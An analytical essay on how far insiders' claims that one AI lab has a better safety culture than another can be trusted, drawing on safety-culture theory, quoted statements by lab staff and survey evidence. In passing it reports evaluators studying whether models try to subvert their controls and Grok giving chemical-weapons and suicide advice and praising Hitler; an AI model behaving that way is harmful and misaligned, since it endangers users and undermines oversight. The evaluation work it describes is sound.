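# How reliable are insiders' comparisons of safety culture at AI labs?

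## What is a safety culture, and what does comparing two of them require?

A few companies, known as labs, build the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Insiders are current or former employees, board members or contractors who know things about at least one lab that the public does not. Many insiders have said publicly that one lab takes safety more seriously than another. Job seekers, journalists and lawmakers act on such remarks, partly because they can check so little themselves. How much to trust these comparative judgments depends on what a safety culture is and what a person would need to know to rank two of them.

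### From Chernobyl to AI labs

A panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its summary of the review meeting on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The summary left the term's meaning open and gave little guidance on how to assess it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which the panel wrote to fill these gaps, defines it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention "warranted by their significance". This depends on the policies, money and clear lines of responsibility that management provides, and on how staff respond. Following good procedures mechanically is not enough, since the panel also asks for alertness, thought and sound judgement.

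Attitudes are intangible, so the panel proposed to judge them by their tangible signs. It also predicted that everyone in the industry would read the description of a good safety culture and answer, "But this is what we do already". Anyone who interviews lab employees will meet the same difficulty. To address it, the panel gave detailed statements of what one should expect to find and an appendix of questions for self-examination.

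Other industries took up the term. The National Academies of the United States, writing about offshore oil and gas, cite an estimate that more than 2,250 papers had referred to safety culture by 2009. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, reports that no universal definition exists and lists several rivals, from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". For AI labs, a workable definition is the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. Careful testing is easy when nobody is waiting for the model, so an observer learns most when a worrying test result arrives a week before the launch.

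"Safety" also has a looser meaning at an AI lab than at a reactor. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, covers topics as different as user privacy, military use and plans for keeping control of systems that could threaten humanity's existence. Two insiders who both praise a lab's safety culture may have different topics in mind.

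Safety climate is a narrower idea than safety culture. It is what employees say about safety at their workplace at a given time, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), a training guide, describes climate as more short-term than culture and says people are more conscious of it. It adds that climate often reflects whether current conditions match people's values. This complicates comparisons between labs. If two labs run identical safety tests, but one has hired mostly people who fear a catastrophe from AI, that lab's staff may well report a worse climate because they hold the same conditions to a higher standard.

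### Three layers, and who can see them

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divides a group's culture into three layers by visibility. The most visible layer is artifacts, which are whatever a newcomer sees and hears, including the building, the organisation chart, the rituals and the way people behave in meetings. Schein also counts climate as an artifact, produced by the deeper layers. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein gives the example of pyramids, which the Egyptians built as tombs and the Maya built as both temples and tombs.

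An AI lab's most visible safety artifacts are its safety framework and its system cards. A safety framework is the lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on how it tested the model for safety.

The second layer is stated values, which are what members say ought to happen. Much of a safety framework's content belongs to this layer. Schein warns that such values may guide conduct, but may also be rationalisations or hopes for the future. Hewlett-Packard promoted consensus and teamwork in its "HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

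The deepest level is unspoken assumptions, which Schein considers the essence of a culture. They start when a leader suggests a way of handling a problem. The group tries it, it works several times, and eventually people forget that it was ever open to debate. The IAEA training guide gives examples from safety, such as the beliefs that accidents come from carelessness, that a properly designed plant is inherently safe, and that "risks have to be taken to achieve targets". A plausible counterpart at an AI lab would be the belief that developers can always patch a flaw after release.

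Outsiders see little beyond published artifacts and stated values, and that material is thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. xAI scored 50% with a commitment to possibly survey employees about important future developments in AI. Anthropic also scored 50%, with a commitment to compulsory periodic training in information security. A reader would learn little from either commitment about what happens when a test threatens a launch date. The Future of Life Institute supplements the public record with company questionnaires, though only five of its nine companies returned one. It still concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

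An employee sees far more artifacts, including unpublished ones such as who gets promoted, which objections managers dismiss, and whether they actually delay launches. The employee can then compare the lab's stated values with its conduct. Assumptions are harder to see, even from inside, because people don't notice the ones they share. According to Schein, they tend to dismiss anyone who lacks a shared assumption as a foreigner or as crazy. So an employee may readily notice a broken promise but miss a belief that the whole office holds. Each employee also sees only part of the office. Departments and teams develop their own cultures, according to the IAEA guide, so a safety researcher and a product manager can describe the same lab differently without either being wrong.

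When employees assess a rival lab, they are outsiders again, and their own lab's culture can mislead them. According to the same guide, people evaluate other cultures by reference to their own, which they begin to perceive only when they encounter a different one. Schein writes that someone who associates informality with playing around will typically see inefficiency when visiting an informal organisation. An engineer used to formal sign-offs could misread a rival lab in the same way. Schein's two remedies are to live in the other group for long enough or to question its members closely.

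### Kinds of insider

Current staff have the most up-to-date knowledge, but their pay and careers depend on the lab they describe. Former staff can speak more freely, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise their former employer. Their knowledge ends on the day they left, and the industry changes by the month. People who have worked at two labs come closest to Schein's first remedy, but they usually saw the labs in different years, perhaps from different jobs, and they had some reason for moving. Board members can see across departments and know how the largest decisions were made, but much of their information comes through the managers they oversee.

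The newest kind of insider is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access to non-public information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, after committing his own company to them voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that they are needed because a lab cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore examine this material on the public's behalf, and should hold no shares in the company they assess. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and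 Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

These people vary in how closely their position resembles an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who spent four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, with access limited to an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not approved in advance. According to a safety researcher NPR interviewed, no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to talk to more employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. These limits may be tolerable for a study of model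 behaviour, but they are severe for a study of culture, because unspoken assumptions would show in unguarded talk among colleagues.

Publication terms also differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. In that review, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly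 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

A single team of evaluators can examine several labs at once, which almost no employee can do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. The report assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies and touched only briefly on culture. Such evaluations arguably should cover culture more fully. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors assess whether a lab has a culture of actively looking for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents. It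 borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial up to "generative" ones.

### Three different claims

Insiders make three kinds of claim that listeners often confuse. The first is a report on the speaker's own lab. Amodei, for example, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue for the sake of its mission, and an OpenAI manager quoted by NPR says the company gives assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools. A reader can't learn from either remark how any other lab behaves. The second is an opinion of a rival, such as an Anthropic engineer's view that OpenAI rushes its launches, or the reverse. Only the third kind, "we are more careful than they are", is a comparison, and it requires knowledge of both labs, from about the same period and by the same standard.

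An insider can know their own lab very well and know hardly more about another lab than a newspaper reader does. Their comparison is then no better founded than their knowledge of the other lab, however much authority their job gives them. Listeners may also infer a comparison that the speaker didn't make. When a former employee describes serious failings at a lab, listeners may conclude that a competitor is safer, although the former employee has said nothing about the competitor and its failings might be worse.

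### Taking a comparison apart

In measurement theory, reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements agree, and validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. If fifty employees of one lab all call it safer than its rival, their answers are highly reliable. But their agreement is weak evidence of validity, because they may all be repeating what they heard in the same company meetings.

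Suppose that an insider scores both labs from 0 to 10. Each score consists of the true value, plus the insider's bias about that lab, plus an effect of how the insider reads the scale, plus chance. Subtracting the rival's score from the home lab's score gives:

> stated difference = true difference + (bias about own lab − bias about rival) + difference in how the scale is used + noise

There is a **true difference** in safety culture when, for example, one lab holds a model back until a safety test is finished and the other releases it with the test incomplete. A single number simplifies this difference, because a lab can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. For instance, the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in five of its six areas and OpenAI first in the sixth.

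Bias distorts a comparison by the insider's bias about their own lab minus their bias about the rival. If a loyal employee scores their own lab one point too high and the rival one point too low, two equal labs appear two points apart. A bias that applies equally to both labs, such as general gloom about the industry, cancels out. For an embittered former employee, the difference can be negative, which makes their old lab look worse relative to the rival than it is.

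Insiders at different labs may use the same rating scale differently. An engineer among very anxious colleagues might give a testing routine a 5, while an engineer at a more relaxed lab gives the same routine an 8. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves against those around them. Having one person score both labs does not fully remove the problem, since that person may judge their own lab by its daily conduct and the rival by its published documents.

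**Noise.** The same employee gives a lower score on the evening after a bad meeting than a month later.

Asking more employees at one lab reduces random error but not the bias they share. If individual answers vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average of 100 independent answers has a standard deviation of only about 0.2, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The loyal employees' two-point bias stays the same. Asking the rival's staff as well can offset that bias. If they are equally loyal, they will put their own lab two points ahead, and the average of the two groups will be zero, which is the true difference in this example. If they favour their own lab by only one point, the average will still put the first lab half a point ahead.

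## What have insiders said about rival labs, and on what evidence?

The table below lists ten prominent statements, made between 2020 and November 2026, that a listener might take as rankings of labs by safety. The last column gives each statement's basis: direct observation at work, the lab's publications, hearsay, or inference from something else, such as the lab's need for profit. All the speakers come from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, but because the list is incomplete, this doesn't show that people at Google DeepMind or Meta avoid such remarks.

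| Date | Speaker | Employer | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Founders of Anthropic | OpenAI, then Anthropic | OpenAI's leaders do not take safety seriously enough | Direct observation of OpenAI, as former employees later recounted it |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Safety at OpenAI has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Direct observation of OpenAI; no rival mentioned |
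| 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, then Safe Superintelligence | His new company will avoid a "competitive rat race" | Direct observation of OpenAI; a plan for the new company |
| July 2025 | Boaz Barak | OpenAI | xAI's conduct over its chatbot Grok is "completely irresponsible" | Public documents and the public product |
| July 2025 | Samuel Marks | Anthropic | xAI is "reckless"; Google and OpenAI at least test their models and report on it | Public documents and the public product |
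| April 2026 | Elon Musk | OpenAI's board until 2018; xAI since 2023 | OpenAI cannot be safe, because it seeks profit | Inference |
| May 2026 | Rosie Campbell | Formerly OpenAI | xAI's approach to safety is probably worse than OpenAI's | Direct observation of OpenAI; apparently inference about xAI |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic until he resigned | Many at OpenAI have not grasped the stakes; Anthropic's staff have, but race anyway | Direct observation of both |
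| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks | Anthropic | AI developers do believe that AI could kill everyone, as Coxon says | Knowledge of colleagues' views; no comparison of labs |
| November 2026 | Steven Adler | Formerly OpenAI, now Guidelight AI Standards | Many researchers he knows think Anthropic the likeliest company "to get everyone killed" | Hearsay |

Only one of the ten, Coxon's, compares two labs from experience working at both. Other speakers had also worked at two companies, but Leike made no comparison, Sutskever and the founders of Anthropic were comparing OpenAI with companies that barely existed, and Musk testified eight years after he left OpenAI's board.

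### Leaving OpenAI

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees as saying that the founders were mainly motivated by a feeling that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI. Some of these former employees also said that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played a part.

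Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI well, but for a long time the public knew their reasons for leaving only second-hand. In the forum thread *Anthropic's founding team consists of, specifically, people who formerly led safety and policy efforts at OpenAI*, one commenter had heard that they left over how much weight to give safety, and perhaps over the release of the language model GPT-3. The commenter called this hearsay, did not think anyone had said it publicly, and noted that Dario Amodei had still been leading teams focused on safety research. In a separate comment, someone objected that he had led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. If both are right, Amodei led work on both safety and powerful models, so the split was hardly between people who built such models and people who worried about them.

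Whatever their reasons, Anthropic's founders could not yet compare it with OpenAI, because they had observed only OpenAI and could only hope Anthropic would be better. Other founders have been in the same position. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 because he feared that Google would develop and control powerful AI, according to TIME (2026). In 2024 Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence, which he wanted to keep out of the market so that it would not become "stuck in a competitive rat race". TIME, rather than Sutskever, made the implied criticism of OpenAI explicit, counting his company as at least the third that insiders had founded in the belief that they could build superintelligence more safely than their irresponsible competitors. The magazine also observed that the race had sped up with each new entrant.

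Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, made the best-known statement when he resigned in May 2024, complaining that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, which quotes the line, reports that another OpenAI research leader later joined Leike's team at Anthropic. Leike was describing how OpenAI had changed, not comparing it with another lab, so his statement isn't evidence that Anthropic, where he went next, is better.

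Such complaints can still affect rival labs. In the month Leike resigned, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that Altman had misled the board about the company's safety measures. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in Fortune that growing distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping Anthropic recruit researchers. If so, researchers were choosing Anthropic partly because of what insiders had said about OpenAI.

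Several people who left labs in February 2026 also spoke only about their own employers. According to CNN, Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. A former xAI employee said that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged", according to reporting by The Verge cited in Ha (2026), *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*. Even if all these accounts are accurate, they can't be used to rank the three companies, because each person complained about something different and none made the same complaint about a second lab.

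### What Barak and Marks could know about xAI

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, around the time that an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company published no system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, both protested on X. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, collected what they wrote. Barak said he had hesitated to post because he works for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition".

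Their main charge was that xAI had released a leading model without any report on its safety testing. People outside the labs could check this. For *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) looked for a report and asked xAI for it, but the company did not answer her questions about whether a system card existed or would be published.

Nolan also cited xAI's own promises, so readers could judge the company without relying on the opinions of Barak and Marks, who worked for its competitors. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which it promised to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be transparent about its risk assessments.

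The charge also held that other labs do better. Public evidence existed for this too, but it was less clear. Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as labs that customarily publish such reports. However, Google and OpenAI had both recently released models before the reports on them were ready. Marks acknowledged that these two "have issues" but argued that they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", whereas xAI did not. Marks, who worked at none of the three, thus roughly ranked Google and OpenAI above xAI.

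Some of the criticism was about how Grok behaved. Barak wrote that it gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and methods of suicide, and that its "companion mode" amplified the worst existing problems of emotional dependence. Marks pointed out that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Anyone with access to Grok could try to reproduce this behaviour, and xAI confirmed the searches and changed the model's instructions to stop them.

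It was much harder to find out whether xAI had tested Grok 4 at all. Barak said only that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Marks's wording could suggest that xAI did no testing, although he also wondered publicly which tests the company had run and whether it had run them properly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Hendrycks was the only person in the dispute with inside access, and his claim was the hardest for outsiders to check. The two critics' best-supported claims were those that didn't depend on inside access.

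"Reckless" and "irresponsible" go further than any of these facts, since they are judgements about how xAI makes decisions. xAI may have published no report because it skipped the tests, because it ran them and disliked the results, or because it ran them and decided that writing them up was not worth a delay. All of these would reflect badly on its safety culture, but they would call for different remedies, and Barak and Marks could not tell from outside which was true. They knew from their jobs what a system card normally contains and roughly what it takes to produce one, so their view that the omission was serious deserves more weight than a casual reader's. But they were judging a public record, and an academic who had never worked at a lab could have had the same expertise.

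The main charge was so easy to check that the critics' motives matter little to it. Even if both men had wanted to damage a competitor, the system card would still have been missing. The charge that xAI publishes no safety reports was also specific enough that anyone could see it stopped being true when xAI later published a risk management framework and its first model card. The dispute then moved to quality, where judgement counts for more. For example, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI's criterion for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, which in its view has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

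### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and others, alleging that they had abandoned the organisation's charitable mission. Several insiders testified under oath at the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, before the jury dismissed the suit. Lying is riskier under oath, but a witness who has never worked at a lab still lacks first-hand knowledge of it.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk what he knew about the company's safety procedures, Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he said, "Why would it be a card?", though his own company publishes the equivalent under the name "model card".

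It is legitimate to infer a safety risk from the profit motive, and many people who have never worked at a lab do so. But the inference applies to xAI as well as OpenAI, since both are for-profit companies. Savitt asked whether xAI had the same safety risk, and Musk answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. To rank OpenAI below xAI, Musk would have needed evidence that profit had distorted decisions more at OpenAI, and his answers about OpenAI's procedures contained none.

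Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing OpenAI for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), had far more to report. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, summarised her evidence. She had watched the company turn from research towards commercial products. She also worried that the directors who joined after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023 lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. When OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024, it offered its members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She had direct knowledge of these matters, and a court could test her account against company records and other employees' accounts.

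She also compared OpenAI with two other companies. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes a Business Insider report that she thought xAI's approach to safety was "likely" inferior to OpenAI's. The remark did not help Musk's lawyers, who had called her, so she probably didn't make it to please them. This suggests that she was sincere, but not that she was well informed, and the word "likely" suggests that she was making an estimate.

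Her other comparison went back to November 2023, when Campbell supported Altman's return despite misgivings about the company. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft. According to a SarkariForms repost of the Business Insider article, she believed Microsoft would be even less devoted to AI safety. So a safety researcher supported Altman partly because of her opinion of a company she did not work for. She may have been right about Microsoft, and she had to decide within days, when no better evidence was available.

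Former OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley testified by video that the company had a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Her account partly relayed what senior staff had told the board, and it too was only about OpenAI.

### Coxon, who had worked at both

Jacob Coxon spent about three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". CTech quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our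 lives"* (Nolan, 2026) omits the word "many" and attributes the failing to OpenAI's "staff", which turns a claim about some of them into one about the company.

In an interview for TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly, while people at OpenAI were more guarded. He thought this was partly because OpenAI leaked more, which made candid discussion difficult and hid what its executives really believed. He also said that OpenAI has "many more people" who are there just for the money or haven't thought about the stakes.

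This is the best evidence in the table for a difference between two labs, since the same person did the same kind of work inside both. It specifically concerns how employees think and talk about danger. Coxon did not say that Anthropic tests its models more thoroughly or that OpenAI ignores warnings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners. His verdict that both labs are irresponsible therefore rests more on an argument about racing, which outsiders can assess, than on anything he witnessed. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

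Even the contrast in attitudes has weaknesses. Coxon attributes the guardedness at OpenAI to fear of leaks, so some employees who seemed not to have thought about the stakes may have thought about them a good deal and said nothing. He also knew the labs at different times. He was at Anthropic in 2026, when AI was improving quickly and, in July, more than 1,300 employees of several labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. People at OpenAI may have been talking more openly by then too. Four months is also a short time to get to know a company that had more than 5,000 employees by November, and a pretraining researcher might hear frank debate over lunch every day without ever sitting in on a launch decision.

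Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, says that two current Anthropic employees responded "in agreement".

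They agreed with Coxon's account of how much AI researchers fear AI. As reported, neither of them addressed his contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI, so it still rests on his account alone. Someone else who had worked at both labs could corroborate it, ideally someone who had moved in the opposite direction. Another employee who has worked only at Anthropic could confirm only half of the claim, that its staff debate the risks openly.

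According to Nolan, Marks said that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear "less responsible" rivals. Coxon described the same belief at Anthropic, and told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that helps to justify pushing ahead. So besides guiding job seekers and journalists, the belief that rivals are worse can give a lab a reason to build dangerous technology faster. Most of the people inside a lab who hold that belief have presumably never worked for those rivals.

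### Adler's acquaintances

As of late November, the harshest ranking of Anthropic came from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Adler later helped found Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for AI developers. He told Fortune, for Nolan's article on Anthropic's culture, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

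Adler is reporting what his acquaintances say, so the quotation is hearsay about Anthropic itself. In the quotation, he doesn't say how many researchers he meant, whether any of them had worked at Anthropic, or whether he shares their view. They may also have formed that view together, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Nolan's article contains more direct evidence about Anthropic. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. They were comparing Anthropic with its own past rather than with other labs.

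The statement also may not be about safety culture. The chance that a company causes a catastrophe depends on both how careful it is and how powerful its models are, so a careful company at the frontier may be more dangerous than a careless one with weak models. Adler's acquaintances might think Anthropic is reckless, or they might expect it to build superintelligence first. In the second case, they could accept everything Coxon said about how well its staff understand the danger and still consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe.

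## How much can an insider see of their own lab, and of a rival?

Jacob Coxon had worked at both labs he compared, but he could vouch for little beyond how the people around him talked. Most insiders have worked at only one lab and seen only part of it.

### One desk in a large company

Calvin French-Owen spent about a year at OpenAI, where he helped build the programming agent Codex, and published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) soon after he left. He wrote that the experience of working there varied by team, because some teams sprinted constantly while others watched over long training runs or kept a steadier pace. On safety, he saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, bioweapons and self-harm, than to the risk of AI seeking power. He added that this was what he saw from his position, and that OpenAI did not publish most of its safety work.

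Labs also deliberately limit what their employees can see. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI practised "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was inside the Strawberry "tent" before discussing the model in shared office space. Evaluators have similar rules. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased models by codename.

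There are good security reasons for such rules, but they hide the test results of an unreleased model and the argument about when to release it, which are what an observer of safety culture would most like to see. "I saw my manager overrule a failed test" is informative even from an employee with a narrow view, though it doesn't show how often this happens. "I never saw anyone cut corners" is much weaker evidence, because the speaker may never have been present when anyone had the chance.

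Such knowledge goes out of date quickly when a lab grows fast. When French-Owen joined, his company had a little over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was among the longest-serving 30%. Anthropic had about 160 employees in mid-2023, according to The New York Times, and more than 5,000 by November 2026. Even if none of those 160 had left, they would make up only about 3% of the current staff.

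Ivan Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, published in October 2026, covers months in 2022 and 2023 and disclaims any overall picture of the company. Anthropic released its first public chatbot in March 2023 and its first safety framework that September, so in the period he describes it was only beginning to face conflicts between a launch and a safety test. A job seeker therefore can't learn from the memoir how Anthropic handles those conflicts now, but it may still be evidence of where the culture came from. If Schein is right that a group's deepest assumptions start as a leader's early solutions to problems, someone who was there early may have watched people argue about things that later staff take for granted. A reader would need a more recent insider's account to learn whether that culture survived a roughly thirtyfold expansion.

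### Managers and engineers give different answers

Two people at the same organisation, looking at the same hazard in the same year, can disagree enormously. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated and wrote a personal appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that at management's odds, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

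Richard Feynman asked three engineers and their manager at the NASA centre responsible for the shuttle's engines to write down, without conferring, the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. He reports in his memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), that the engineers answered about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him he said 1 in 100,000. Four people are a tiny sample, but the manager worked with these engineers and presumably had access to everything they knew.

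NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. Two losses are too few for a precise estimate, but the rate is closer to the engineers' figure than to management's. Feynman suggested that managers may have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's success and keep the funding coming, or may have sincerely believed it because they and their engineers hardly communicated. The second explanation is more troubling for anyone relying on insiders, because a sincere manager would pass any test of honesty and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

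Hospital surveys show the same pattern with far more people and a much smaller gap. For *The culture of safety* (2003), Singer, Gaba, Geppert and colleagues wrote to all the attending physicians, all the senior executives and a random tenth of other staff at 15 Californian hospitals. Of the 6,312 people contacted, 47% replied. On average, 18% of answers were "problematic", meaning they suggested that a safety culture was missing, and frontline workers gave more of these than senior managers did. In *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals* (2008), a later survey of 92 hospitals by Singer, Falwell, Gaba and colleagues, the difference was 4.8 percentage points. Frontline workers gave problematic answers about 1.4 times as often as senior managers, which implies rates of roughly 17% and 12%, and supervisors came in between.

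Neither survey establishes which group was right. Nurses may see hazards that executives never hear about, but they may also not have been told about repairs that executives know of. The surveys do show how a comparison can go wrong. If a researcher hears only from the managers of one hospital and only from the nurses of an identical one, the second will appear to have 40% more problems.

Something similar could easily happen with AI labs, since founders, team leaders and a former board member made about half of the ten statements in the table above. If the hospital pattern holds, such people will tend to describe their own labs generously, even apart from any influence of loyalty or money. Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees at AI companies are more worried doesn't necessarily contradict this, because he was talking about the danger of the technology. A chief executive can be very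 frightened of AI and still be quite satisfied with how the company handles it.

### Looking at a rival from outside

An employee learning about another lab starts, like everyone else, with what it publishes, which seldom shows how the lab made a decision or who argued against it. In October 2026, for example, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that counted against Anthropic, including a revision of its safety framework that dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reviewed both lists and called the company's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate. Calvin and Mowshowitz are outsiders, and an OpenAI engineer judging Anthropic from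 the same two lists would be in much the same position.

Friends at the other lab can supply what publications leave out, such as which manager people fear or whether anyone laughed at the safety team's objections. The social world around the labs is small enough for such talk to spread. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges doubts METR's independence for this reason, since an accountant with such ties to a client would generally have a conflict of interest. These ties also carry information, but unevenly. People choose friends who think as they do, so a safety researcher probably hears mostly from the rival's safety researchers. Need-to-know rules and confidentiality contracts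 also restrict sharing of the most important facts.

People who change jobs bring first-hand knowledge, but they move mostly in one direction. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 report on technology hiring that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. As a result, people at Anthropic can more easily find a colleague who has worked at OpenAI than the other way around. But what those former employees know goes out of date, and their accounts leave out the views of people who were content to stay at OpenAI.

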